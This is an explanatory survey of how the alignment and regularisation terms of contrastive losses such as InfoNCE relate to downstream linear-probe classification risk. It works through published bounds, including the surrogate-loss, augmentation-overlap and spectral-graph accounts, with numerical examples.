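# How the alignment and regularisation terms of contrastive losses bound downstream classification risk

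## Contrastive losses, frozen features and what a risk bound has to show

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, or encoder f, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Training adjusts the encoder until two altered copies of one photograph get similar feature vectors and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones. The features can then be used for other tasks, such as sorting photographs into dogs and lorries with only a few labelled examples. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard sequence, which is to train the encoder without labels, then either adjust it further on labelled data or put a light prediction head on top. Most of the theory concerns the simplest case, in which the encoder stays frozen and the head is a linear classifier.

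A risk bound states that the downstream classifier's expected loss or error is at most some function of the contrastive loss, plus terms that describe the data and the encoder. Contrastive training uses no labels, so any link between a small contrastive loss and few classification errors must come from how the altered copies are generated or from the kind of function the encoder is.

### From one photograph to a loss

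A program crops a photograph of a dog at random, resizes the crop, shifts the colours and perhaps blurs the result. Each image produced this way is a view. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and one of them serves as the anchor. A negative sample is a view of another photograph, drawn independently. It may well show something else, such as a lorry, but it could also show another dog. M is the number of negative samples per anchor.

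The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It amounts to a multiple-choice question: given the anchor and a set of M + 1 views, which one is the positive? Each candidate gets a probability, larger the more its feature vector points the same way as the anchor's. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct candidate. Write u for the feature of the anchor, v for that of the positive and n_1 to n_M for those of the negatives. Then

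loss = −E log [ exp(u·v/t) / ( exp(u·v/t) + exp(u·n_1/t) + … + exp(u·n_M/t) ) ].

E is the average over random draws of photographs and views, u·v is the dot product, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature t controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

Encoders of this kind usually end with feature normalisation, which rescales every feature vector to a fixed length r, nearly always 1. All features then lie on a sphere, and when r = 1, u·v is the cosine of the angle between u and v. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain that without a fixed length, scaling up all the features can make the probabilities arbitrarily sharp. An encoder that already ranks the positive first could then push its loss towards zero without changing the angles between features.

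Practitioners often compute the contrastive loss on the output of a small extra network, then discard that network before the labelled task. The theory, however, mostly assumes that the loss and the classifier are both applied to the output of the same function f.

### Splitting InfoNCE in two

Set M = 1 and t = 1, and let n be the feature of the single negative. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so

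loss = E[ −u·v + log( exp(u·v) + exp(u·n) ) ].

For any two vectors, |u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v. Both lengths are 1 here, which gives |u − v|² = 2 − 2u·v, and hence −u·v = |u − v|²/2 − 1. Substituting this and taking the average yields

loss = L_align/2 − 1 + L_reg,

where L_align = E|u − v|² is the alignment term and L_reg = E log( exp(u·v) + exp(u·n) ) is the regularisation term. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, build their analysis on exactly this split. To see it with numbers, suppose the two dog views have similarity 0.8 and the dog and the lorry have similarity 0.1. The squared distance between the dog views is 0.4, so the first part is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The logarithm comes to 1.203, and the loss to 0.403.

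The split is exact, but L_reg still depends on alignment. The positive similarity u·v also appears inside the logarithm, so L_reg falls when the two views of one photograph become less similar. (The whole loss still rises, because L_align/2 grows faster than L_reg shrinks.) Papers therefore divide the loss in different ways. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) writes a general contrastive loss as L_align + λ·L_reg and leaves the positive similarity inside L_reg. InfoNCE with one negative fits that form with λ = 2, apart from an overall factor of one half and a constant.

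Wang and Isola begin with the same split for M negatives and a temperature. They note that once the views of every input coincide, the positive contributes only the constant exp(1/t) inside the logarithm, and the rest depends on how far apart different inputs lie. They call an even spread over the sphere uniformity. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) goes further and removes the positive from the denominator, citing earlier experiments in which this improved performance. The first term then measures only alignment and the second involves only negatives, but the loss is no longer exactly the one above. The difference becomes small when there are very many negatives, because the positive is one item in a long sum. It is large with one negative, so a value of "the regularisation term" from one paper cannot be used directly in another paper's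 bound.

### Why neither term is enough

Some artificial encoders show how little each number determines by itself. The examples assume ten equally common classes, one negative, t = 1, unit-length features and far more photographs than dimensions. They also assume that the feature space has enough dimensions for two random directions to be nearly perpendicular. The formula above then gives the following values.

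| What the encoder does | L_align | L_reg | Loss | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps everything to one point | 0 | 1.693 | 0.693 | 10% |
| Gives every view its own random direction | 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | about 10% |
| Gives every photograph its own random direction, shared by all its views | 0 | 1.313 | 0.313 | about 10% |
| Gives every class its own direction, perpendicular to the others | 0 | 1.351 | 0.351 | 100% |

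If the encoder maps every input to one point, alignment is perfect, but the positive and the negative are equally similar to the anchor. The correct candidate therefore gets probability one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. A classifier that receives the same vector for every photograph can only guess. The regularisation term exists to prevent this collapse. If the encoder instead gives every view a random direction, L_reg falls by a full unit, but alignment is lost and the loss is again log 2.

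The encoder that scatters photographs while keeping their views together is the more troubling case. Its features carry no information about class, yet its loss of 0.313 is the lowest value this loss can approach. The average similarity of two independently drawn features equals the squared length of the overall mean feature, so it cannot be negative, and since the loss is a convex function of the similarities, it cannot go below log(1 + 1/e). The encoder with perfect accuracy has a higher loss because one negative in ten comes from the anchor's own class (a class collision) and coincides with the positive. Moving the ten class directions as far apart as possible lowers its loss only to 0.325.

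Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for N training photographs and K classes. If the features of different photographs are randomly distributed on the sphere and the views of each photograph agree, the alignment and separation parts both reach their minimum, yet accuracy is at most 1/K plus a remainder that is close to zero for large N. N must be large because a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit arbitrary labels on about d points. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different construction. They show that for any number of negatives, given enough feature dimensions, there is an encoder whose InfoNCE loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum even though every class has its mean feature at the origin.

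### Which classifier a bound is about

Researchers usually test an encoder f by freezing it and training one weight vector w_k for each class on labelled features. The classifier picks the class with the largest w_k·f(x). The best classifier of this form is the linear probe, and its expected loss is the downstream risk. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this risk as the infimum of the expected loss over all weight matrices, and later papers use the same definition.

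An infimum is awkward in a proof, because the best weights generally have no formula. Arora and colleagues get around this by picking weights that do have one. Their mean classifier uses the class centres, w_k = mu_k, where mu_k is the mean feature vector of class k. Since the class centres are one of the choices open to the linear probe,

loss of the linear probe ≤ loss of the mean classifier,

and any upper bound on the right-hand side also bounds the left. Labels appear in the definition of the centres, but only for the purposes of the proof. Nobody has to use the mean classifier in practice, although Zhang and colleagues, pointing to the experiments of Arora and colleagues, describe its performance as comparable to that of the trained one.

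The inequality holds in only one direction, so a poor mean classifier does not prove that the encoder is poor. When classes stretch along a shared direction, the mean classifier can fail even if the classes are separable with better weights.

Huang and colleagues work with the nearest-centre classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose centre is closest. This too is linear. Expanding the squared distance gives

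|f(x) − mu_k|² = |f(x)|² − 2 mu_k·f(x) + |mu_k|²,

and the first term is the same for every class. The closest centre is therefore the one with the largest value of mu_k·f(x) − |mu_k|²/2, which is a linear score with the bias −|mu_k|²/2. That bias makes a difference when the centres have different lengths, and they often will, because the centre of a widely spread class of unit vectors lies nearer the origin. Take the centres (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and the feature (0.8, 0.6). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.7, so the mean classifier picks the class centred at (1, 0). The squared distances are 0.40 and 0.10, so the nearest-centre classifier picks the other. A bound for the nearest-centre classifier thus carries over to the best linear classifier with a bias, and not automatically to a probe without one.

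Huang and colleagues bound an error rate, whereas a probe trained on cross-entropy minimises a different quantity. They expect such a probe to do better than the nearest-centre classifier, but only the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors is certain to do at least as well. A bound on cross-entropy does, however, give a bound on the error rate. Whenever a classifier picks the wrong class, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. For instance, if the cross-entropy is guaranteed to be at most 0.2, the error rate is at most 29%.

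### From one photograph to one class

For either classifier to work, the features of a class have to lie close to their centre compared with the distance between centres. This condition concerns different photographs of the same class, whereas the alignment term measures the distance between two views of the same photograph. Every bound has to derive closeness within a class from closeness between views, and the encoder that scatters photographs shows that the loss alone does not guarantee that one follows from the other.

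Wang and colleagues measure this shortfall with the internal discrepancy, which is the mean distance between the average feature of an input's positives and the centre of the input's class. It is 0 for the encoder with one direction per class and about 1, the radius of the sphere, for the encoder that scatters photographs, even though the two encoders' losses differ by less than 0.04.

Contrastive training can bring photographs of a class together without labels when crops of them look alike. Huang and colleagues give the example of two dogs in front of different backgrounds. The full images have little in common pixel by pixel, but a crop of each may show just the head, and the two heads look alike. Training gives each photograph features close to those of its own head crop, so if the two crops have nearby features, the two photographs do too.

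That "if" needs an assumption, because the crops are similar and not identical, and an encoder could in principle send them to opposite ends of the sphere. The Lipschitz constant L rules this out. It is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs, so that

|f(x_1) − f(x_2)| ≤ L·|x_1 − x_2|

for every pair of inputs. With L = 5, two crops at distance 0.1 have features at most 0.5 apart. With L = 100 the same inequality allows a distance of 10, which is no restriction at all on a unit sphere, where no two points are more than 2 apart.

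The literature contains four main accounts of how the gap closes. The substitute-loss account, which began with Arora and colleagues, treats a positive pair as two independent draws from one class, so aligning positives already pulls the class together and the contrastive loss can stand in for the supervised one. *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* (2021) adds a lower bound to the upper bound, and *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds two distance terms that depend on how the views are generated. In the overlap-graph account of Zhang and colleagues, two photographs are neighbours if they have a view in common, and alignment spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the class. The smooth-encoder account, shared by Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, requires only that views come close, a property they call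 (sigma, delta)-augmentation, and uses the encoder's Lipschitz constant to control the effect of the remaining distance.

The inductive-bias view is more of a challenge to the other three. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that a theorem cannot explain why contrastive learning works if it ignores which functions a network can represent and how training selects among them. The paper constructs a two-class problem in which two encoders reach the same minimal loss of 4.939, but one has perfect accuracy and the other 50%. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the question further by considering how pairs are sampled as well as the encoder's bias.

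## The contrastive loss as a substitute for the supervised loss

Supervised learning already relies on substitute losses. The error rate changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so practitioners minimise cross-entropy instead, knowing that a small cross-entropy guarantees few errors. The substitute-loss account treats contrastive learning the same way. If the mean classifier's loss is at most the contrastive loss plus known constants, then making the contrastive loss small enough must produce a good classifier, regardless of how L_align and L_reg change during training. The account is attractive because it removes the need for a separate theory of the two terms. Under its assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines.

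### Positives drawn from a latent class

Arora and colleagues assume that the data come from latent classes, such as "dog" or "lorry", which the learner never observes. Class k has probability p_k and its own distribution over inputs. A positive pair consists of two independent draws from one randomly chosen class. A negative sample comes from a second class, chosen with the same probabilities and independently of the first. The downstream task uses the same classes. In the simplest version, a linear classifier must tell two different classes apart, and the risk is the average over such pairs of classes.

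In this model, the positive partner of a dog photograph can be any other dog photograph. The model assumes nothing about the shape of the class distributions, and its only assumption about the encoder is that the features have bounded length. Classes may overlap, so a photograph of a dog beside a tree can belong to both "dog" and "tree".

With one negative, the contrastive loss is the average of ℓ( f(x)·f(x+) − f(x)·f(x−) ), where x is the anchor, x+ the positive, x− the negative, and ℓ(v) = log2(1 + exp(−v)). This is InfoNCE with M = 1 and t = 1, except that the logarithm has base 2, which multiplies every value by 1.44. Base 2 makes ℓ(0) = 1, so the loss is 1 when the anchor is equally similar to the positive and the negative. The proof also works for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v).

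### From random samples to class centres

Write Con for the contrastive loss and Sup for the mean classifier's average loss on two-class tasks. Let a be the class of the anchor and the positive, and b the class of the negative. The collision probability q is the chance that a and b coincide. Then

Con = E ℓ( f(x)·f(x+) − f(x)·f(x−) )

≥ E ℓ( f(x)·mu_a − f(x)·mu_b )

= (1 − q)·Sup + q·ℓ(0)

= (1 − q)·Sup + q.

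The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average here is over x+ and x−, with the anchor and the two classes held fixed. Given its class, the positive is independent of the anchor, so its average feature is the class centre mu_a. The average feature of the negative is likewise mu_b. The contrastive loss can also be read as the average loss of a classifier whose weight vectors are the features of single random examples, and replacing each of these with its class average cannot raise that loss.

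The third line separates the cases. With probability q the two classes are the same, the centres cancel and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. Otherwise the expression is the mean classifier's loss on a task with two different classes. Rearranging gives Lemma 4.3 of the paper:

Sup ≤ (Con − q) / (1 − q).

For ten balanced classes, q is 0.1. An encoder that maps each class to its own perpendicular unit vector has a contrastive loss of 0.351, or 0.507 in base 2, so the lemma gives Sup ≤ (0.507 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.452. This is the exact value of Sup, because Jensen's inequality holds with equality when all features of a class coincide. The encoder makes no errors, but a loss of 0.452 guarantees only an error rate of at most 45.2%, since each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1. The remaining loss comes entirely from the short feature vectors, and the bound would drop to 0.010 if they had length √5 instead of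 1.

Theorem 4.1 accounts for training on a finite sample. The encoder with the smallest loss on the training data has a Sup of at most (Con − q)/(1 − q) plus an error term divided by 1 − q, where Con can be that of any encoder in the same family. The error term is larger for richer families and approaches zero as the number of training examples increases.

### What class collision costs

The lemma is useful only if some encoder can make Con small, and same-class negatives limit how small it can be. The loss can be written as Con = q·Same + (1 − q)·Diff, where Same is the average loss when the negative shares the anchor's class and Diff is the average loss otherwise. Same is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, so Con is at least q. Con can also be far above q, because Same increases as the features of a class spread out.

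Arora and colleagues bound the excess with the intra-class deviation s(f). For each class, take the standard deviation of the features along the direction in which they vary most, and multiply it by the mean feature length. Averaging over classes, with weights proportional to p_k², gives s(f). The result, apart from the sampling error, is

Sup ≤ Diff + c·(q/(1 − q))·s(f),

where c is a constant (the proof gives √2 for the hinge loss). The factor q/(1 − q) is 1/99 for a hundred balanced classes, 1/9 for ten and 1 for two. With many classes the penalty is minor. With few, it can swamp everything else.

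The contrastive loss can be a poor substitute for the supervised loss even in a small example. Suppose two classes are equally common, one with features (1, 2) and (1, −2) and the other with (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The class centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mean classifier's hinge loss is zero. But the contrastive hinge loss is 2.25, because members of the same class can differ widely in the second coordinate. The lemma therefore gives Sup ≤ (2.25 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3.5, which is too loose to be useful. An encoder that maps everything to the origin has a contrastive loss of 1. If these were the only two encoders available, minimising the contrastive loss would select the second, even though it cannot separate the classes. Arora and colleagues use a similar construction to show that contrastive learning need not find the best encoder in a family. They recover a weaker guarantee by assuming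 that some encoder keeps each class tightly concentrated and separates the centres by a margin.

Their experiments used labels to draw positives from the same class, so they match the model by construction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the mean classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy on two-class tasks with contrastive features and 95.9% with features trained on labels. On sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with each article as a class, it reached 97.7% with either kind of features. The supervised loss also roughly followed the contrastive test loss during training. These results support the inequality where its assumption holds, but they do not test the assumption itself.

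### A bound from both sides

A linear probe usually has to distinguish all K classes at once. *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (Merad, Yu and colleagues, 2020) extends the lemma to this case. With one negative and natural logarithms, it bounds the mean classifier's loss by Con/p_min + log K, where p_min is the probability of the rarest class. A classifier that gives every class the same probability already has a loss of log K, so the bound adds no information about the best linear probe. A second inequality, for balanced classes, removes the added log K but multiplies the loss by roughly the number of competing classes. For the encoder with ten perpendicular classes, it gives a bound of 2.82, while guessing has a loss of 2.30 and the true loss is 1.46.

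*On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* gets rid of the multiplier. Let Sup_K be the mean classifier's cross-entropy over all K classes, and let features have length at most r. For any number M of negatives,

Con + D_low ≤ Sup_K ≤ Con + D_up.

The difference Sup_K − Con is the surrogate gap. For balanced classes its limits are

D_up = log(K/M) + 2 log cosh(r²),

D_low = log(K·M/(M + 1)²) − 2 log cosh(r²),

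where cosh(z) is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). (For unequal classes, K in D_up becomes K² times the largest class probability, and log K in D_low becomes the entropy of the class probabilities.) Con now has a coefficient of exactly 1 on both sides, whereas the factors in earlier bounds depend on M and K and can become enormous. The two limits lie 4 log cosh(r²) + 2 log(1 + 1/M) apart, which is about 1.74 for unit-length features and many negatives.

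For the same ten perpendicular classes with 64 negatives, the contrastive loss is 3.35, so Sup_K must lie between 0.60 and 2.36. The true value, 1.46, is near the middle, but the upper limit is slightly worse than guessing, even though the encoder separates the classes perfectly. A low temperature makes the interval much wider, because dividing similarities by t has the same effect as setting r² = 1/t. At t = 0.1, the limits are more than 37 apart.

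In experiments on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, the contrastive and supervised losses moved during training along paths nearly parallel to the bounds, so a drop in the contrastive loss came with a drop of about the same size in the supervised loss. This slope may be better evidence than the bounds themselves that the contrastive loss can substitute for the supervised one.

The proof of the upper bound treats the two parts of InfoNCE very differently. Nearly all the work goes into the log-sum-exp part:

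1. Drop the positive from the sum, which can only make the logarithm smaller.
2. Replace each negative's feature with its class centre, by Jensen's inequality.
3. Turn the sum over M random centres into a sum over all K classes. This needs Jensen's inequality in the opposite direction, so the proof flips the sign of every similarity, averages over the negatives' classes inside the logarithm, and flips the signs back. The flips produce the cosh terms.

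The alignment part, −E f(x)·f(x+), stays unchanged until the last line of the derivation, where it becomes −E f(x)·mu_a, the corresponding part of the supervised loss. The upper bound needs independent positives only for this step. The whole surrogate gap therefore comes from the regularisation term, and the questionable independence assumption concerns only the alignment term. The lower bound also uses independence only once, to make the same replacement.

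### Leaving out same-class negatives

A more recent version of the account does not assume independence. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) compares two losses that both use views of the same image as positives. The self-supervised loss treats all other images as negatives. The supervised loss, called NSCL (negatives-only supervised contrastive loss), uses labels to exclude images of the anchor's class from the negatives, but it does not pull those images together.

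For each anchor, the losses differ by log(1 + A/B), where A sums the exponentiated similarities to same-class images and B sums those to all other classes. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every exponential lies between 1/e and e. With K balanced classes A/B is at most e²/(K − 1), and therefore

0 ≤ self-supervised loss − NSCL ≤ log(1 + e²/(K − 1)).

This holds for every encoder and every way of generating views. The theorem has no temperature. Including one replaces e² with exp(2/t), and the guarantee then depends heavily on t:

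| Classes | Largest gap, t = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.439 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 13.1 |

At t = 1, the guaranteed gap falls below 0.1 with 72 classes and below 0.01 with about 740. Luthra and colleagues trained image encoders on random subsets of classes and found that the measured gap shrank as the number of classes increased and stayed below the bound at every checkpoint. The measured gap grew slightly during training, as expected when same-class images become more similar and A increases.

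They also prove that the encoders with the lowest possible NSCL map every class to a single point and place the K points symmetrically, as far apart as possible. Even combined with the small gap, this result is not enough to explain why classes emerge without labels, because the inequality holds equally for a random labelling with classes of the same size and so cannot by itself single out the real classes. The gap can also be larger than the difference in NSCL between a good encoder and a poor one. With 100 classes, the ideal encoder's NSCL is only 0.010 below that of an encoder that scatters photographs while keeping each photograph's views together. The theorem allows the two losses to differ by up to 0.072, and the self-supervised loss is in fact 0.007 lower for the scattered features.

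Measured accuracy also shows a difference that the losses barely register. Linear probes trained on 100 labelled images per class gave these test accuracies:

| Dataset | Self-supervised | NSCL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The accuracy gap is larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, though the guaranteed loss gap is much smaller. Still, 61.7% accuracy over a hundred classes is well above the 1% expected from guessing, and Luthra and colleagues partly explain why. Their bound on the error of a classifier trained on few labels depends mainly on how much a class varies along the line joining two class centres, relative to the distance between them. Self-supervised training cut this variation about tenfold but reduced the total spread of the classes only modestly. For two-class tasks, the bound guarantees an error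 below 45% with 500 labels per class and at most 25% with practically unlimited labels. These guarantees are better than chance but weak, and they depend on variation measured with labels, not on the value of the contrastive loss.

Two losses can be close in value and still lead to different features. A follow-up paper, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025), examines this by training pairs of networks from the same starting weights, on the same batches and views. It compares their features using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two encoders produce the same pattern of similarities between images. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the self-supervised and NSCL networks scored 0.87. The self-supervised network scored only 0.043 against a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss that, unlike NSCL,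 pulls whole classes together. Agreement with NSCL was higher with more classes and higher temperatures, and it declined when training went on much longer. The networks' weights diverged steadily during training.

The self-supervised features agree with the NSCL features for a good while, but NSCL is a rather weak form of supervision. On Tiny-ImageNet, the linear probe reached 44.6% on self-supervised features and 45.8% on NSCL features, but 52.6% on features trained with cross-entropy. The theoretical support for the agreement is weaker than the empirical evidence. Luthra and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two similarity patterns, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the accumulated learning rate, and they acknowledge that it can become vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training.

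### Two crops of one photograph

The main objection to the 2019 model is that real positive pairs differ from those it assumes. Two crops of a dog photograph show the same animal in the same light, often against the same background. One crop therefore reveals far more about the other than the label "dog" does, so the average feature of the positive, given the anchor, is not the class centre.

Without independence, Lemma 4.3 can be false. The encoder that scatters photographs but keeps their views together has a contrastive loss of 0.313, or 0.452 in base 2. Its class centres all lie close to the origin, so Sup is about 1, the loss from giving two classes equal probability. With ten classes, the lemma would give Sup ≤ 0.391. If the positives were other photographs of the same class, this encoder's contrastive loss would also be about 1 and the lemma would hold.

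Arora and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that latent classes may overlap and be fine-grained. Two crops of an image are much closer to independent draws from "this dog on this sofa" than from "dog". With such fine classes, though, the guarantee is about distinguishing this dog on this sofa from other such scenes. One could classify dogs by adding up the probabilities of all the fine classes that contain a dog, but that requires a weight vector for every fine class, whereas a linear probe has only one for "dog".

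*On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* acknowledges that data augmentation breaks the independence assumption, but argues that the effect is limited. Each proof uses the assumption once, to replace E f(x)·f(x+) with E f(x)·mu_a, and these differ by at most 2r². Adding 2r² to the upper bound therefore makes it valid for any views. For unit-length features, this adds 2 to a bound that was already no better than guessing in the ten-class example.

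The size of the correction can be worked out exactly. Let V be the mean squared distance between a feature and its class centre. For unit-length features E f(x)·f(x+) equals 1 − L_align/2, and E f(x)·mu_a equals 1 − V, so

correction = V − L_align/2.

The average squared distance between two independent draws from a class is 2V, so the correction is zero, as it should be under the model. For real crops, L_align may be close to zero while V is anything up to 1. The correction therefore never exceeds 1, which is half the general allowance. The encoder that scatters photographs reaches this maximum, so no smaller constant works for every encoder.

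With the correction, the upper bound for real views is Sup_K ≤ Con + D_up + V − L_align/2. The alignment term again appears separately, along with V, a within-class spread closely related to the internal discrepancy. The contrastive loss does not control V, so bounding it requires information about how views of different photographs relate to one another.

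## Bounds from overlapping views, without a smoothness assumption on the encoder

Crops of two photographs can be identical, as when tight crops of two cars show the same wheel. Any encoder then gives both crops the same feature vector. In *Chaos Is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use such shared views, which they call augmentation overlap, to bound downstream risk. Zhang and colleagues extended the bound in 2025. Chains of shared views limit the within-class spread V, so the bound needs no assumption about how far the encoder can stretch distances.

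### Why views have to overlap

Wang and colleagues start from the encoder that scatters photographs but keeps each one's views together. They prove that it may do no better than chance when augmentations are so weak that no two photographs share a view. Aligning one photograph's views then doesn't affect any other photograph, so the encoder can put each one anywhere on the sphere. With enough photographs, every region contains nearly equal numbers from each of the K classes, so a classifier that assigns the region to one class is right about one time in K.

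This construction fails when photographs share views. Wang and colleagues describe the sharing with an augmentation graph, whose vertices are the training photographs. An edge joins two photographs if some augmentation of each gives exactly the same image. They assume label consistency, meaning that both views in a positive pair belong to the same class. They also assume intra-class connectivity, meaning that a path of edges connects any two photographs in the same class, even if those two share no view.

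Suppose that alignment is perfect and that photographs x_1 and x_2 share a view, so that t_1(x_1) = t_2(x_2) for some augmentations t_1 and t_2. If each photograph also counts as one of its own views, then

f(x_1) = f(t_1(x_1)) = f(t_2(x_2)) = f(x_2).

Repeating the argument along a path shows that the whole class has the same feature vector, so V = 0. The middle equality holds for any function, smooth or not, because both sides apply it to the same input. One theorem in the 2022 paper assumes that the encoder is smooth, but the proof never uses this assumption.

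### The bound, term by term

The bound applies to InfoNCE without the positive in the denominator, with t = 1 and unit-length features. Let Con be the value of this loss and Sup_K the mean classifier's cross-entropy over K balanced classes. Subtracting log M from one and log K from the other turns the sums inside the logarithms into averages:

Con − log M = −E f(x)·f(x+) + E log [ average over the M negatives of exp( f(x)·f(x−) ) ],

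Sup_K − log K = −E f(x)·mu_y + E log [ average over the K classes of exp( f(x)·mu_k ) ],

where y is the class of x. On this scale guessing scores 0, and the best possible arrangement of ten classes scores −0.93.

The first parts differ only in that one uses the positive's feature and the other uses the class centre. The positive's feature f(x+) is the class centre mu_y plus a remainder. Since f(x) has length 1, its dot product with the remainder is at most the remainder's length, which averages at most √V. Replacing the positive's feature with the class centre therefore raises the first part by at most √V on average.

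Getting from the negatives to the class centres takes two steps. An average over M random negatives differs from the average over all possible negatives, and Zhang and colleagues put the resulting error at no more than e/√M, which is 0.17 for 256 negatives. After that, the proof can replace each class's negatives with their centre at no cost, by Jensen's inequality. Together the steps give

Sup_K − log K ≤ Con − log M + √V + e/√M.

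A lower bound comes from running the argument backwards. Jensen's inequality now works against the proof, and replacing class centres with individual negatives costs up to V/2:

Sup_K − log K ≥ Con − log M − √V − V/2 − e/√M.

This last term depends on how quickly the slope of the log-sum-exp function can change, and again not on the smoothness of the encoder.

The upper bound gives reasonable values at both extremes. For ten perpendicular classes, each mapped to a single point, V is 0, and both sides approach −0.84 as the number of negatives grows. For the encoder that scatters photographs in a high-dimensional space, Con − log M is close to −1, which is lower than for the perfect classifier. But V is close to 1, so the bound is about 0, the score for guessing.

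In between, √V is larger than necessary. The exact difference between the two alignment parts is V − L_align/2, the same correction that makes the substitute-loss bounds valid for real views. For example, if V is 0.04, the theorem adds 0.2 when at most 0.04 is necessary.

### A chain of five photographs

Trained encoders rarely align views perfectly, so Wang and colleagues also consider weak alignment, where the features of any two views of one photograph are at most epsilon apart. Let D be the diameter of the class's graph, which is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two photographs. They add up the distances along a path and conclude that features in one class are at most D·epsilon apart. The √V in the upper bound then becomes D·epsilon. The 2025 version has 2D·epsilon because its proof also allows for positives with different labels.

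In a row of five photographs of one class, each sharing a view with the next, D = 4. Each photograph has two equally likely views. The first photograph shares one of its views with the second, the second shares its other view with the third, and so on. This makes six distinct views, with five steps from the first to the last. Each step stays within one photograph, so it covers at most epsilon. The outermost views can therefore be almost 5 epsilon apart, whereas the published argument allows only 4 epsilon.

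To put numbers on this, place the six features along an arc of the sphere with neighbours 0.1 apart. The ends are then 0.495 apart. A positive pair consists of the same view twice in half of all draws and of two neighbouring views in the other half, so L_align is 0.005. The spread V works out at 0.022. Replacing the positive with the class centre has the following cost, depending on how one bounds it:

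| Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Exact, V − L_align/2 | 0.020 |
| Half the squared largest distance, with 5 epsilon as that distance | 0.125 |
| √V | 0.149 |
| D·epsilon (2022) | 0.4 |
| 2D·epsilon (2025) | 0.8 |

The miscounted step doesn't matter here, because D·epsilon is still well above √V. The bigger problem is that the 2025 version is about 40 times the true value and accounts for most of the 0.93 gap between a perfect ten-class encoder and guessing. Most of the excess comes from treating every pair of features in the class as if they were as far apart as possible, when their average distance is small.

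### Weak links in the chain

Epsilon is the largest distance between the features of any positive pair, but training minimises an average, L_align, so a small L_align does not guarantee that epsilon is small. The difference is serious when two photographs rarely produce the view they share.

Suppose that the third and fourth photographs in the chain each produce their common view only once in a thousand draws. An encoder could then send the first three photographs to one pole of the sphere and the last two, along with the common view, to the opposite pole. Only the third photograph can produce a positive pair split between the poles, and it does so in about 0.2% of its draws, so L_align is 0.0016. V is 0.96, almost the maximum. The graph is still connected and its diameter is still 4, but epsilon is now 2, so the bound is vacuous.

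A graph with weighted edges can deal with this. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) use the views as vertices. The weight w(x, x') of an edge is the probability that a random photograph yields x and x' as its two views, so two views that rarely come from the same photograph have a weak edge between them.

The number λ measures how strongly the views within one class are connected. It is the smallest possible ratio of half the average squared difference of g across a positive pair to the variance of g over the class, where g is any non-constant function on the views of the class. This is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix used to measure how well connected a graph is. λ is 0 if the class falls into disconnected pieces and 1 if positives are independent draws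 from the class.

Applying the definition to each coordinate of f and adding up the results gives, for views that never cross between classes,

V ≤ L_align/(2λ),

with λ taken from the worst-connected class. The exact correction is therefore at most (L_align/2)·(1/λ − 1). For positives drawn independently, λ = 1 and the correction disappears, as it should in the 2019 model of Arora and colleagues. For the evenly weighted chain, λ is 0.095 and the correction is at most 0.024, close to the true 0.020. With the rare link, λ drops below 0.001, which correctly indicates that a small L_align no longer guarantees much.

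This inequality needs only the average alignment that the loss measures. Zhang and colleagues also have a version of their bound with eigenvalues, but they use the eigenvalues to estimate the diameter, which they still multiply by the worst-case epsilon.

### The spectral contrastive loss

HaoChen and colleagues use the weighted graph to design a loss of their own:

loss = −2·E f(x)·f(x+) + E ( f(x)·f(x−) )².

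For unit-length features, the first term equals L_align − 2. The second is the regularisation term, which penalises the squared similarity of independently drawn views. This penalty is smallest when their features are perpendicular, whereas the InfoNCE loss keeps decreasing as negatives move further apart.

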